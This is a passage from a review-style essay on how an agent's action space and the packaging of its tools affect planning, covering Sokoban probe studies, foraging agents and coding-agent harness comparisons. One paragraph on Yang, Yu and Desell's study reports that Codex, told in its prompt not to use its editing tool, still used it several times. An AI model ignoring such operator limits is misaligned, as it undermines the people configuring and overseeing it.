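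A probe for one square reads the 32 numbers that a layer stores there and computes a weighted sum for each of the five values. It has only 160 weights, too few to work out a plan by itself. Probes trained on the board alone did far worse. Probes that also read the eight surrounding squares did only slightly better, so the network seems to store its prediction about a square in the part of its memory that corresponds to that square.

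The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes with errors such as a missing arrow. The paths grow as the network updates its memory. Some extend forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several can grow at once.

This resembles *bidirectional search*, a planning method that searches forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. With four options per step and a ten-step solution, two five-step searches consider 2 × 4^5, or 2,048, sequences, compared with about 1 million for a simple forward search.

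The network also revises its plans. In one level, it replaced a short, blocked route for a box with a longer one. In another, it changed which box should go to which target. The researchers selected these examples by eye, so they are weaker evidence that the network evaluates its plans than a systematic count would be. A test over 1,000 levels provides further support. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do.

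### Changing a plan to change behaviour

A probe can find information that a network stores but doesn't use. To find out whether the agent acted on its plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. Each probe has a direction in the network's memory for each value, such as "up" or "never". The researchers added that direction to the memory of a chosen square:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k

Here g(x, y) is the list of 32 numbers for the square at position (x, y), and w_k is the probe's list of weights for value k.

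The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. They wrote "never" onto squares along the short route and added an arrow at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. They tried this on 200 levels where the agent had two routes and 200 where a box did. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

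| Layer edited | Agent takes long route: probe direction | Agent takes long route: random direction | Box takes long route: probe direction | Box takes long route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied widely, but edits using the probe directions did much better in every layer. In the examples shown, the arrows on the rest of the board also changed to fit the edit, which suggests that the network formed a new plan instead of just changing its next move.

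The plans also appeared in training as the agent started to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, and the copies with more accurate arrows gained more from the extra time. The agent had four moves throughout, so the change came from training.

This is strong evidence that a large action space isn't necessary for planning, but it is less clear how far the result extends. The researchers found similar evidence in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, but leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment. Sokoban also suits this method because its rules are local and its board matches the layout of the network's memory.

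### Foraging in a larger world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares where the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. After it eats in one place, the cows nearby run out for a while, so it has to move on and come back later. The reward at each step is highest when health, food, water and energy are all above half. The layout is new in each episode.

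The researchers based ForageWorld on the game Craftax and switched off the actions that had no use in the new task. They used PPO to train agents that had a recurrent memory of 512 units for three billion steps. The agents learned to explore a new area in widening loops and then return directly to places where they had found food. Agents without recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

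The researchers fitted a statistical model to the agents' decisions 50 steps before they ate, to see how they chose where to return. The agents preferred places where they had seen more cows, had eaten less often and had visited more recently, and avoided places where they had met more predators. No single action takes an agent back to a safe place with many cows, so the agents had to carry out such a choice through many small moves.

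The researchers also used simple decoders to predict an agent's position from its memory. The decoders did better than a baseline for up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, but only if the agent had also been trained to report its current position relative to where it started. Agents trained without this extra task performed worse in large areas, although their movement patterns looked much the same.

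This evidence for planning is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. An agent's memory can predict where it will be in 50 steps without comparing the places it could go. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also didn't edit the predictions to see whether the agent would change course. They found goal-directed behaviour over long periods, and both memory and an added training task contributed to performance.

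### Depth against branching

Planning can be hard because there are many options to compare or because their consequences lie many steps ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) separates these difficulties with a simple puzzle for language models. The model is given a list of connections that form a star, with several branches of equal length leading out from a central node. It is also told which node lies at the end of one branch, and it has to name the first node on that branch.

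All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the connections to find the right one. With k branches of m nodes each, the graph has 1 + k·m nodes, and a random choice among the first nodes is right one time in k. The researchers can vary the number of branches and their length independently. They used 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and those that the researchers trained saw puzzles of only one depth at a time.

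A model counts as reaching a depth if it scores reliably above chance there with at least one number of branches, which is an easier standard than solving every puzzle. A small network with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached a depth of three but not four. The much larger Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got no deeper after training on the task. Qwen 3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached five. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, but it reached seven when the prompt included solved examples.

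Larger models improved much more at handling branches than at handling depth. The small network failed with ten branches of three nodes because it could not learn to name a node next to the centre. Qwen 2.5-7B solved these 31-node graphs perfectly, but it failed at a depth of four with every number of branches, including two, where the graph has only nine nodes. Models that were prompted without training showed the same pattern. They failed on a 13-node graph with two branches of six, though they easily solved larger but shallower graphs.

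The models mainly struggled to find the method. Models trained on shallower puzzles did better than chance at depths of up to eight, but models trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight never did. Models trained instead to write out the path backwards from the target solved puzzles of depth 20 after only 20 training updates.

Each branch of a star is a single path, so adding depth lengthens the routes without adding more of them. The models therefore failed at depth even without the exponential growth in routes that makes long plans hard to search. The result concerns reasoning about a graph without writing out the steps, and an agent that can write notes or act step by step can work around this limit. But it suggests that a model's ability to choose among many options is weak evidence of how far ahead it can look.

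### How often to plan

Another question is when an agent should write out its plans. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, on a graph that the agent had to explore while seeing only part of it, and in Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional *Minecraft*. The researchers told the agent to write a plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never, and ran each version 100 times.

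Agents did better when they planned at a moderate frequency than at either extreme. In Crafter, the agent got furthest when it planned about once every four steps. In the graph navigation task, the agent that planned at every step retraced its path the most. Its new plans often conflicted with old ones, so it kept switching goals before reaching any of them.

The researchers describe the decision as a comparison of benefits and costs. The benefit of a new plan is the expected improvement over continuing with the old one:

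A_plan = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)]

Here V is the future reward the agent can expect in situation c if it follows plan p. The costs are the text the model has to generate, the time this takes and the instability caused by changing course. Changing course would not make a perfect planner unstable, so the best interval depends on how good the model's plans are as well as on the task.

Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 recorded games. One version learned from the actions alone, and the other from the same actions and the plans behind them. The version with plans did better. With further reinforcement learning, it also improved faster at first, but both versions levelled off at about the same point.

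The trained planning agent could also follow plans written by people. With these plans it found a diamond, the hardest goal in Crafter, which none of the agents managed on their own. The agent's in-game actions had always been sufficient for this, so it needed better plans rather than more actions.

### Thinking as an extra action

Stopping to think can itself count as an action, which enlarges the action space without changing what the agent can do to the world. Hanna and Corrado (2025) used this idea in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* to work out when an agent will learn to stop and think.

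In their model, the agent has a "thought state" as well as a world state. An ordinary action changes the world, and a thought action changes only the thought state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of future rewards by a factor γ, which is slightly below 1. If a thought action moves the agent from thought state τ to τ′ in world state s, its value is γ·v(s, τ′), where v is the reward the agent can expect from then on. Training therefore favours the thought action only if this value is higher than that of every ordinary action available now. This requires the agent to already behave better in τ′ than in τ.

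So whether thinking helps depends on the starting policy. If the agent behaves equally well or badly in all of its thought states, thinking only wastes time. A perfect agent wouldn't use thought actions either, because it could take the right ordinary action at once. Thinking is useful when an agent has some relevant skills but doesn't yet apply them in the right situations.

Hanna and Corrado connect this to the effective horizon, H, a measure of search difficulty introduced by Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan. For tasks where the only reward is for reaching a goal, the bound they use implies that the number of sequences to search, A^H, is at most A·log(2T)/p, where A is the number of actions, T is the length of the task, and p is a lower limit on the chance that the starting policy reaches the goal after any given action. Adding a fifth action to a set of four raises the bound by a quarter if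 p stays the same. If the new action also raises p by a factor of 25, the bound falls by a factor of 20.

The researchers tested the theory on a five-by-five grid. The agent could move in four directions or output one of three letters, which had no effect on the grid. In pretraining, it learned to go to the bottom-right corner after the letter A and to the top-left corner after B. It then had to learn a new task, which was to visit the bottom-right corner and then the top-left. The researchers let some agents use the letters and prevented others from doing so.

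Among the pretrained agents, those that could output the letters learned much faster. Once trained, such an agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. The pretrained agents without the letters also began to learn. They could partly replace the letters with movements, since a few steps down tended to trigger the habit of walking to the bottom-right corner. Agents without pretraining learned nothing, with or without the letters.

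This experiment comes close to testing the number of options alone, because the extra actions didn't change the agent's reach. Their effect depended entirely on what the agent had learned before. But the behaviour they produced isn't planning in the full sense, because the letters select a skill and nothing in the experiment required the agent to predict and compare the results of using it.

### When an extra action makes foresight less useful

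Sokoban can also be used to test whether new actions reduce planning. In a variant called Pukoban, the player can pull boxes as well as push them. The following argument is based on the rules and still needs to be confirmed by experiment.

Pulling gives the player as many as four more options, for a total of eight. It also lets the player undo any push. If the player pushes a box one square to the right, pulling it to the left puts both back. A push can undo a pull in the same way. The player can therefore always return to the starting position, so a solvable level remains solvable whatever the player does. In ordinary Sokoban, by contrast, a bad push can permanently put some positions out of reach.

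Under the reward that Guez and colleagues used, an agent in ordinary Sokoban can lose the 10 points for completing the level through one careless push. If the agent can also pull, it can reverse the push and lose only 0.02 points for the two steps. So pulling gives the agent more options and greater reach, but it removes one of the main reasons to look ahead.

An agent that can undo its moves still has other reasons to plan. It has to finish within 120 steps, and it still has to work out where to go next. *Push-Pull Block Puzzles are Hard* (2017) proves that some puzzles with both pushing and pulling are still PSPACE-complete or NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. According to *Pushing Blocks without Fixed Walls via Checkable Gizmos* (2025), the hardness proofs for optional pulling all assume fixed walls, which Sokoban has. These results are about the worst possible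 levels, and on typical levels an agent that can correct its mistakes may do well with much less foresight.

The nearest experimental evidence is in *Physically Embedded Planning Problems* (2020). Mirza, Jaegle and colleagues built a version of Sokoban in a physics simulator, where the agent is a ball that rolls into boxes. The simulator allows moves that the rules of Sokoban forbid. The ball can push boxes diagonally or push two at once, and it can sometimes free a box from a corner by rubbing along its side. In a second version, they put pegs in the floor at the corners of the grid squares, which blocked most of these moves. The ball had the same controls in both versions.

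The researchers compared three kinds of agent. One trained on the task alone. The other two also received suggestions for the next position to aim for and a reward for reaching it. The suggestions came either from an expert, which was a trained Sokoban agent, or from a random choice among the legal moves. On the hardest levels, with four boxes, the agents had these success rates:

| Agent | Without pegs | With pegs |
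|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 62.9% | 9.4% |
| Random suggestions | 97.7% | 30.2% |
| Expert suggestions | 95.0% | 54.6% |

Expert suggestions raised the success rate by 24 percentage points with pegs but were no better than random ones without them. One would expect this if good plans matter more when mistakes are harder to undo.

Mirza and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the expert's advice may have fitted the version without pegs less well because it came from an agent trained on the ordinary rules. The pegs may also have made boxes harder to move. They had little effect on simple steering, since the agent without suggestions still solved 99.8 percent of the easiest levels, which have one box. The experiment changed several things at once, and the researchers didn't look for plans inside the agents.

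### The case for breadth

There are still good reasons to think that more actions can lead to more planning. An agent with only one possible action has nothing to plan, and each additional route to a goal gives an agent another option to compare. Suppose that the length of each route is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that picks a route at random travels 0.5 on average. If it can predict the lengths and choose the shortest of n routes, it travels 1/(n + 1) on average. Planning therefore saves an average distance of about 0.17 with two routes and 0.4 with nine.

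The saving can never exceed 0.5, so each additional route adds less. More routes help only if they differ and the agent can predict well how much each would save. If its predictions are poor, a longer list mainly gives it more chances to overrate a bad route.

Compound actions may give an agent a stronger reason to plan. If a task takes 20 steps with four possible moves at each step, a complete search covers 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences. Adding 20 compound actions that each carry out five useful steps gives the agent 24 actions. If four of the compound actions in a row can solve the task, the agent has to search only 24^4, or 331,776, sequences. The agent would need 1,024 actions for this search to be as large as the original one.

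This matters more if depth is the main obstacle, as it was for the language models in the star puzzles. Compound actions make a plan shorter but add options at each step, and Xu, Jettkant and Ruis found that larger models improved more on short plans with many options than on long plans with few. The DRC agent may have found a similar shortcut by itself. Its arrows for box pushes show where a box will go but not the steps the agent takes to walk around it.

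Compound actions can shorten an agent's search without making it plan more. An agent with a single action that solves the whole task needs no foresight. Such actions make planning easier, which brings longer tasks within range, but they also move part of the work from the agent to whoever designed the actions. The argument also supports choosing actions well and letting the agent combine them, rather than just adding more. This may help explain why access to a code interpreter can bring new solution methods, and why new strategies kept appearing in hide-and-seek even though the set of actions was fixed.

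### The missing experiment

No study appears to have changed only the action space and then measured planning by the three conditions. Hanna and Corrado came closest to isolating the action space, by blocking actions in otherwise identical agents, but they measured learning speed and the use of thought actions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents that could not injure predators. These agents moved much like agents that could and survived about as long, which suggests that the ability to fight had little influence on their foraging. The researchers did not compare how far ahead the two groups planned.

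Sokoban would suit the tests suggested earlier for the grid robot, because the probes and interventions already exist. Researchers could give DRC agents duplicate moves, fixed chains of moves or the ability to pull. They could then compare how early accurate plans form, how much extra thinking time helps and how reliably edits to the plans change behaviour.

Chains and pulls would shorten some solutions, and an agent may plan less because its task has become easier. To control for this, researchers would have to compare levels with similar solution lengths, or set tighter step limits for agents with more powerful actions. For agents that can pull, they could also add levels where pulling never helps. If those agents still looked less far ahead on these levels, the cause would be what they had learned from a more forgiving game.

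## How the number and packaging of tools affect language-model agents

Extra actions can slow down an agent that learns by trial and error because useful actions make up a smaller share of what it tries. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from its training text what a file search or a shell command is for, so it can often ignore tools irrelevant to its task. But it still has to process a description of every available tool, including those it never uses.

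### How a model calls a tool

A language model agent needs a *harness*, a program that passes messages between the model and the software it operates. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. At each turn, the harness sends the model its instructions, the history so far and a definition of each tool. The model reasons about what to do and writes a tool call. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the history.

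A tool definition gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and the parameters the model has to fill in. The file-editing tool in this harness, for example, needs a file path, the old text and the new text. A tool definition is therefore an action schema. If the model calls a tool that isn't on the tool list, the harness can't run it.

### What each extra tool costs

Tool definitions take up room in the *context window*, the limited number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) that a model can process at once. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from the AI company Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each, before the agent read any request. Some set-ups used more than 134,000 tokens.

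The model receives the definitions again at every step, along with a history that keeps growing. Suppose the definitions take D tokens, the task description takes Q, and each step adds s tokens on average. Over T steps, the model then receives this many tokens of input:

T·(D + Q) + s·T·(T − 1)/2

If an agent's context includes 55,000 tokens of tool definitions at each of 50 steps, the definitions account for 2.75 million tokens. If each step adds 600 tokens, the repeated history accounts for another 735,000. Finishing in 25 steps would halve the tokens spent on definitions and cut those spent on history to 180,000. An agent can therefore use far fewer tokens by doing more in each step, even if it does the same amount of work overall.

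Companies that sell access to models reduce this cost with *prompt caching*: they store the beginning of a prompt and charge less when the same text is sent again. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) note in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* that any change to the stored text invalidates the cache, so a harness that keeps changing its tool list can lose the discount. Cached text also still takes up room in the context window.

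A longer list can also lead the model to pick the wrong tool. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small, older models chose the right tool about 10 percentage points less often when given 100 tools than when given 10. The accuracy of one of them, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 98.4 to 88.2 percent. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites tests with 49 to 741 tools in which performance dropped by 7 to 85 percent. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), irrelevant tools lowered the success rate of several of the four models tested, while *MCPAgentBench* (2025) reports only a slight decline for three larger models.

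The results differ so much that the number of tools is a poor predictor by itself. How easily the model can tell the tools apart also matters. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy falls when designers add tools that resemble existing ones, and Anthropic warns about tools with similar names in its guidance.

A common remedy is to show the model only a shortlist of tools, but this may limit what the agent can do. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) reports a test with a catalogue of 1,168 tools, from which a search program picked those whose names and descriptions best matched the task. A shortlist of eight contained every tool the agent needed in only 48 percent of tasks, and a shortlist of 32 in 75.3 percent. Showing the whole catalogue left nothing out but made the prompt 10 to 30 times longer.

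### Listed actions against schemas

Designers can also shorten the list of actions an agent sees without removing any of the actions it can take. In *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same actions. In one, the agent picks from a list of every concrete action it can currently take, such as "move apple to desk". In the other, it sees only templates, called schemas, and fills in the blanks itself.

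The researchers tested 16 models on 100 tasks from each of four text environments, with at most 30 steps per attempt. One environment, a crafting game called TextCraft, had no list version. The other three gave these results, averaged over the models:

| Environment | Task | Concrete actions at a time | Schemas | Better format, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buying a product that fits a description | 3–10 | 2 | Lists, by 1.6 points |
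| ALFWorld | Household chores | 30–40 | 11 | Lists, by 33.4 points |
| SciWorld | School science experiments | 400–600 | 26 | Schemas, by 8.1 points |

In ALFWorld, every model did better with lists than with schemas. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, completed 87 percent of the tasks with lists and 27 percent with schemas. In SciWorld, 13 of the 16 models did better with schemas. Xu, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the better format changes somewhere between about 35 and 500 actions.

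The environments differ in more than size, however. The scores for ALFWorld are success rates, while those for WebShop and SciWorld are average rewards, which can include partial credit. Lists were shortest in WebShop but made little difference there, so length alone does not explain when they help. One likely reason is that an agent in WebShop can already see the buttons on the page. In ALFWorld, the list also shows which actions are currently valid. Agents with schemas have to work this out, and they made more invalid and repetitive moves there.

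The exact size of the reversal is also uncertain. Two models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1, have identical SciWorld scores in both formats, which may be a copying error. Without these two, the average advantage of schemas is 6.5 points.

A second experiment avoids comparing different environments. The researchers kept the ALFWorld tasks the same and expanded the list of available actions from about 32 to 1,024 by adding fake ones. These looked plausible but either didn't work or had nothing to do with the task. Success rates fell steadily as the list grew, and several models lost between 10 and 29 percentage points.

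This test comes close to isolating the effect of the number of options, because the fake actions didn't let the agents do anything new. It resembles giving the grid robot more buttons, except that the fake actions were useless. The agents got worse even though the researchers considered the fake actions easier to dismiss than the many similar actions in SciWorld.

The crossover between lists and schemas came at longer or shorter list lengths depending on the model's abilities. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were good at working from lists but poor at filling in schemas, so they still did better with 1,024 listed actions than with 11 schemas. Kimi K2 and LongCat were good at both, so schemas became competitive at shorter list lengths. A more capable model may therefore do better with either format, depending on which skill has improved.

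Xu, Zheng and colleagues suggest that some models fill in schemas well because they practiced with tools during training. Kimi K2's developers, for instance, collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones for its training. The explanation is plausible, but Xu and Zheng's team didn't test it directly, since they compared finished models that differ in many ways.

### Three ways to package a coding agent's tools

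Coding agents allow a cleaner comparison. A shell can already do most of what specialised file tools do, so engineers can add or remove those tools with little effect on what the agent is able to do.

Yang, Yu and Desell tested Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5. They gave each agent three sets of tools:

- *Default*: the agent's usual tools, including a shell and separate tools for working with files.
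- *Shell only*: a shell and tools for reading and searching files, but no editing tools.
- *Code only*: a single tool that runs Python or shell code and keeps its state from one call to the next.

The agents worked on 93 computation tasks, such as data analysis, and 100 tasks from SWE-bench. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, in which an agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Each agent tried each task three times with each set of tools. The table compares the code-only version with the cheaper of the other two:

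| Task and agent | Pass rate | Cost | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% | −33.6% | −2.9% |
| Computation, Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% | −15.8% | −2.7% |
| Bug fixing, Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% | +26.0% | +39.9% |
| Bug fixing, Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% | −24.8% | −0.7% |

None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant. Of the differences in cost, only the savings of 24.6 and 19.9 percent were significant, so the 14.4 percent increase may be due to chance. In 74 to 95 percent of tasks, depending on the row, all nine attempts across the three sets had the same outcome.

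The code-only version of Claude Code produced more output on bug fixes because it had to write a script for each change instead of making a short call to the editing tool. The increase tended to be larger when there was more text to edit. Failed attempts accounted for much of the extra cost. On tasks that the agent usually solved with each of the three tool sets, the code-only version cost just 4.1 percent more.

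Codex saved money by combining operations. With code only, it made 17.1 tool calls per bug fix instead of 22.9, while the model ran about 18 times in both cases. It also wrote code that kept long results short, and the 99th-percentile result length fell from about 40,000 characters to 17,000.

The savings came from using one script to do the work of several calls. Removing tools alone did not save money. On bug fixes, the shell-only version of Codex cost 4.8 percent more than the default.

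The comparison is imperfect because the "shell only" agents still had other tools, and about 100 tasks of each kind are too few to rule out small differences in ability. Codex also has no setting that turns off its editing tool, so the researchers told it in the prompt not to use that tool. Codex mostly complied. In a check of 110 attempts per version, they recorded 7 edits with the forbidden tool in the shell-only version and 4 in the code-only version, compared with 344 in the default.

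### Six designs and 11,700 attempts

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) used more designs and repeated each task more often. It took 65 bug reports from SWE-bench Live, a newer collection built to avoid problems that models have seen in training. Qwen3-Coder-30B (the weakest of the three models), Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried every bug report ten times with each of six designs, for 11,700 attempts in all.

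One design had only a shell, and another replaced the shell with Python code. The other four kept the shell and added to it: small tools for searching, viewing and editing files, a search tool that takes questions in ordinary language, a tool for recording hypotheses, or a scratchpad for notes.

The researchers tried to give the agents the same capabilities. The search tool, for instance, started a second copy of the same model, which searched the files with ordinary shell commands. Of the 100 Python actions they examined, 97 had a counterpart in the shell-only design, and the other three were broken code with no clear purpose.

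Each model solved a similar share of the tasks with all six designs, but its consistency varied. To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the chance that k attempts drawn from the n recorded attempts at a task were all successful. If c attempts succeeded, this chance is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An agent that solves a task in nine of ten attempts has a pass^5 of 0.5 but a pass^9 of only 0.1.

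Two agents with the same average success can differ greatly in consistency. An agent that solves each of two tasks half the time and an agent that always solves one and never solves the other both average 50 percent, but the first has a pass^9 of zero and the second has a pass^9 of 0.5.

The small file tools were the only addition that made all three models more consistent at every value of k tested. Qwen gained the most. Its pass^9 rose from 0.020 to 0.094, while Kimi's rose from 0.266 to 0.280 and Claude's from 0.252 to 0.283. With the shell alone, Qwen had made about three errors per attempt. The small tools cut its broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per attempt and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Calls aimed at the wrong file or target rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the stricter tools exposed mistakes that had gone undetected in the shell.

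The same small tools made the stronger models less efficient. Claude had combined an average of 1.5 operations in each shell step. The small tools split this work into separate steps, which raised its input tokens by 20 percent. Qwen had combined fewer operations per step, and its input tokens fell by 32 percent.

Python, by contrast, cut the average attempt from 77 steps to 46 for Qwen, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 80 to 55 for Claude. In most cases the agents produced and received more text per step, but they re-sent the conversation history fewer times.

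The ordinary-language search tool led agents to explore more of the code. Claude opened 64.3 percent of the files that mattered for a task, up from 57.8 percent without the tool, but it also opened more irrelevant files. The final fixes were about as similar to each other as before, so a new tool can change where an agent looks without leading it to a new strategy. Bug fixing is a narrow test of this, since many bugs have only a few sensible solutions.

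### Tools for thinking and planning

The hypothesis tracker and the scratchpad gave the agents extra options that had no effect on the code, and they changed the agents' behaviour very little. In the scratchpad, the models mostly wrote the same reasoning as they did without it. In most attempts with the hypothesis tracker, the agents recorded at most one hypothesis, so they rarely used it to compare explanations.

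Fan and colleagues found a larger effect from a planning tool. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers, the tool raised the success rate of the small model Nemotron-3 30B from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. The share of attempts in which the model changed no files fell from 68.6 to 27.8 percent. For the much larger Nemotron-3 550B, the success rate fell from 67.8 to 65.8 percent, but the average task cost $2.33 instead of $3.31, mainly because the agent spent less time rechecking its work.

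Besides adding the planning tool, the researchers instructed the model to maintain a plan, reminded it to write one before acting and showed it the current plan at every turn. Any of these additions could explain why the planning tool had more effect than the hypothesis tracker. The results also don't show that the agents compared the consequences of different actions. The small model may simply have been less likely to give up early. This explanation fits Hanna and Corrado's finding that extra thought actions help when they bring out skills an agent already has.

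### When a model cannot manage with a shell

Fan and colleagues also compared agents that had only a shell with agents that had eight tools, including the shell. They tested Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of the Nemotron-3 model on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. Each agent tried each task once per setting.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: eight tools | SWE-bench Verified: shell only | Terminal-Bench: eight tools | Terminal-Bench: shell only |
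|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest Nemotron did much worse when it had only a shell. On Terminal-Bench, 66 percent of its shell-only attempts ended after it called tools that it no longer had. It seems to have learned these calls in training and been unable to replace them with shell commands that could have done the same work.

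The largest Nemotron solved slightly more tasks with only a shell than with the full set of tools, and the average cost on SWE-bench Verified fell from $2.33 to $1.11. With only the shell, it wrote more code at a time and went back less often to patch files it had already edited. The median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54.

Mistral's results show that the effect doesn't depend only on a model's general ability. Without the file tools, Mistral scored 23.2 points lower on SWE-bench Verified but 6.7 points higher on Terminal-Bench, though the gain was not statistically significant. Even with all the tools, it used the shell for 71.9 percent of its actions on Terminal-Bench and 40.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Without its usual tools, it ended 32.8 percent of its SWE-bench Verified attempts without editing any file, compared with 1.2 percent when it had them.

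These figures are the main evidence against the idea that packaging has little effect on success. But the researchers changed more than the packaging. Their file tools required the agent to read a file before changing it and checked Python files for errors afterwards, and the instructions to the model also differed.

Results from another harness suggest that these details matter. The testing company Vals AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that Mistral Medium 3.5 solved 66.4 percent of the same 500 tasks with only a shell. That is 21 percentage points more than in Fan and colleagues' shell-only test and close to the model's score with all eight tools. The two tests also used different settings, so comparing them doesn't identify the cause, but having only a shell can't by itself explain Mistral's poor result in Fan and colleagues' test.

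### From SWE-agent to agents with only a shell

In 2024, specialised tools had a clear advantage. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models needed their own software interfaces, just as human programmers benefit from a good code editor. Their system added a small set of commands to the Linux shell. One showed a file 100 lines at a time, others returned at most 50 search results, and an editing command rejected changes containing certain errors.

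With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0 percent of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite when its prompt included a worked example and 16.3 percent when it didn't. An agent with only a shell solved 11.0 percent with an example and 7.3 percent without one. SWE-agent's lead was therefore 7 points when both agents had an example and 9 when neither did. The paper's main reported gain of 10.7 points is larger because it compares SWE-agent with an example to the shell-only agent without one.

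The details of the tools made a large difference. Without the editing command, SWE-agent solved only 10.3 percent of the tasks. Without its search commands, it solved 15.7 percent. With a search tool that showed results one by one, as in many editors for people, it solved 12.0 percent, less than with no search commands, even though it was free to ignore the tool. The agent tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window.

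Later models needed much less help from specialised tools. Members of the SWE-agent project built mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of code that gives the model only a shell. The SWE-bench team now uses it to compare models. According to Yang, Yu and Desell, it has solved more than 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified. By September 2026, Vals AI had recorded 97.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 with the same harness. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores can hardly rise further.

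These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because both the models and the set of tasks have changed. But they show that a capable model can fix almost all of these bugs without specialised tools. SWE-agent's original advantage therefore reflected the limits of GPT-4 Turbo as well as the design of the shell.

Vals AI also tested a few models in more than one harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6 percent of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 percent with Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 solved 82.6 percent with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 percent with Codex. Mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a shell, cost at least twice as much per task with both models, in contrast to the savings that Fan and colleagues found for the largest Nemotron. Harnesses also differ in their instructions and in how they manage the history, so a simpler set of tools doesn't guarantee a cheaper agent.

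### Does packaging change the path or the result?

When the packaging of tools changes but what a capable coding agent can do stays about the same, the change seems to affect how the agent works more than whether it succeeds. Yang, Yu and Desell found that costs differed by up to a quarter, while pass rates were almost the same. Xu, Saghir and colleagues found large differences in the number of steps agents took and the files they opened, but little change in average success. An agent with a shell can reproduce most missing tools, so removing them usually makes its work harder rather than reducing what it can do.

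The ALFWorld results are a clear exception. Lists and schemas gave agents the same possible actions, yet the average success rates differed by 33.4 points. One reason may be the limit of 30 steps per attempt, because an agent loses a step each time it fills in a schema wrongly and can eventually run out. Fan and colleagues allowed up to 300 steps, and Yang, Yu and Desell allowed an hour per attempt, so a detour was much less likely to cause failure. Differences in an agent's path can therefore affect the result when time, money or room in the context window is short.

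The rule also fails when a model cannot use the set of tools it is given. The smallest Nemotron had a shell that could do the work but kept calling tools that no longer existed. It could do less in practice, although the actions available to it had barely changed. For weaker models, a few familiar tools can therefore matter as much as new capabilities.

It is less clear what happens outside coding, because most of these tests used software tasks, and shell commands and Python are common in the text that models learn from. In Bechard and colleagues' comparison on business software, the shell may have done better partly because it let the agent do things that the narrow tools did not. A fair test would need an office or customer-service task in which every set of tools allows exactly the same operations.

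An agent's intermediate actions can also matter, even when it completes its task. Before the next version started, Yang, Yu and Desell's harness discarded every file the agent had changed, so a mistaken command on the way to a correct fix had no lasting effect. In a live system, the same command might delete a customer's records.

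## What agents gain when they can write code as an action

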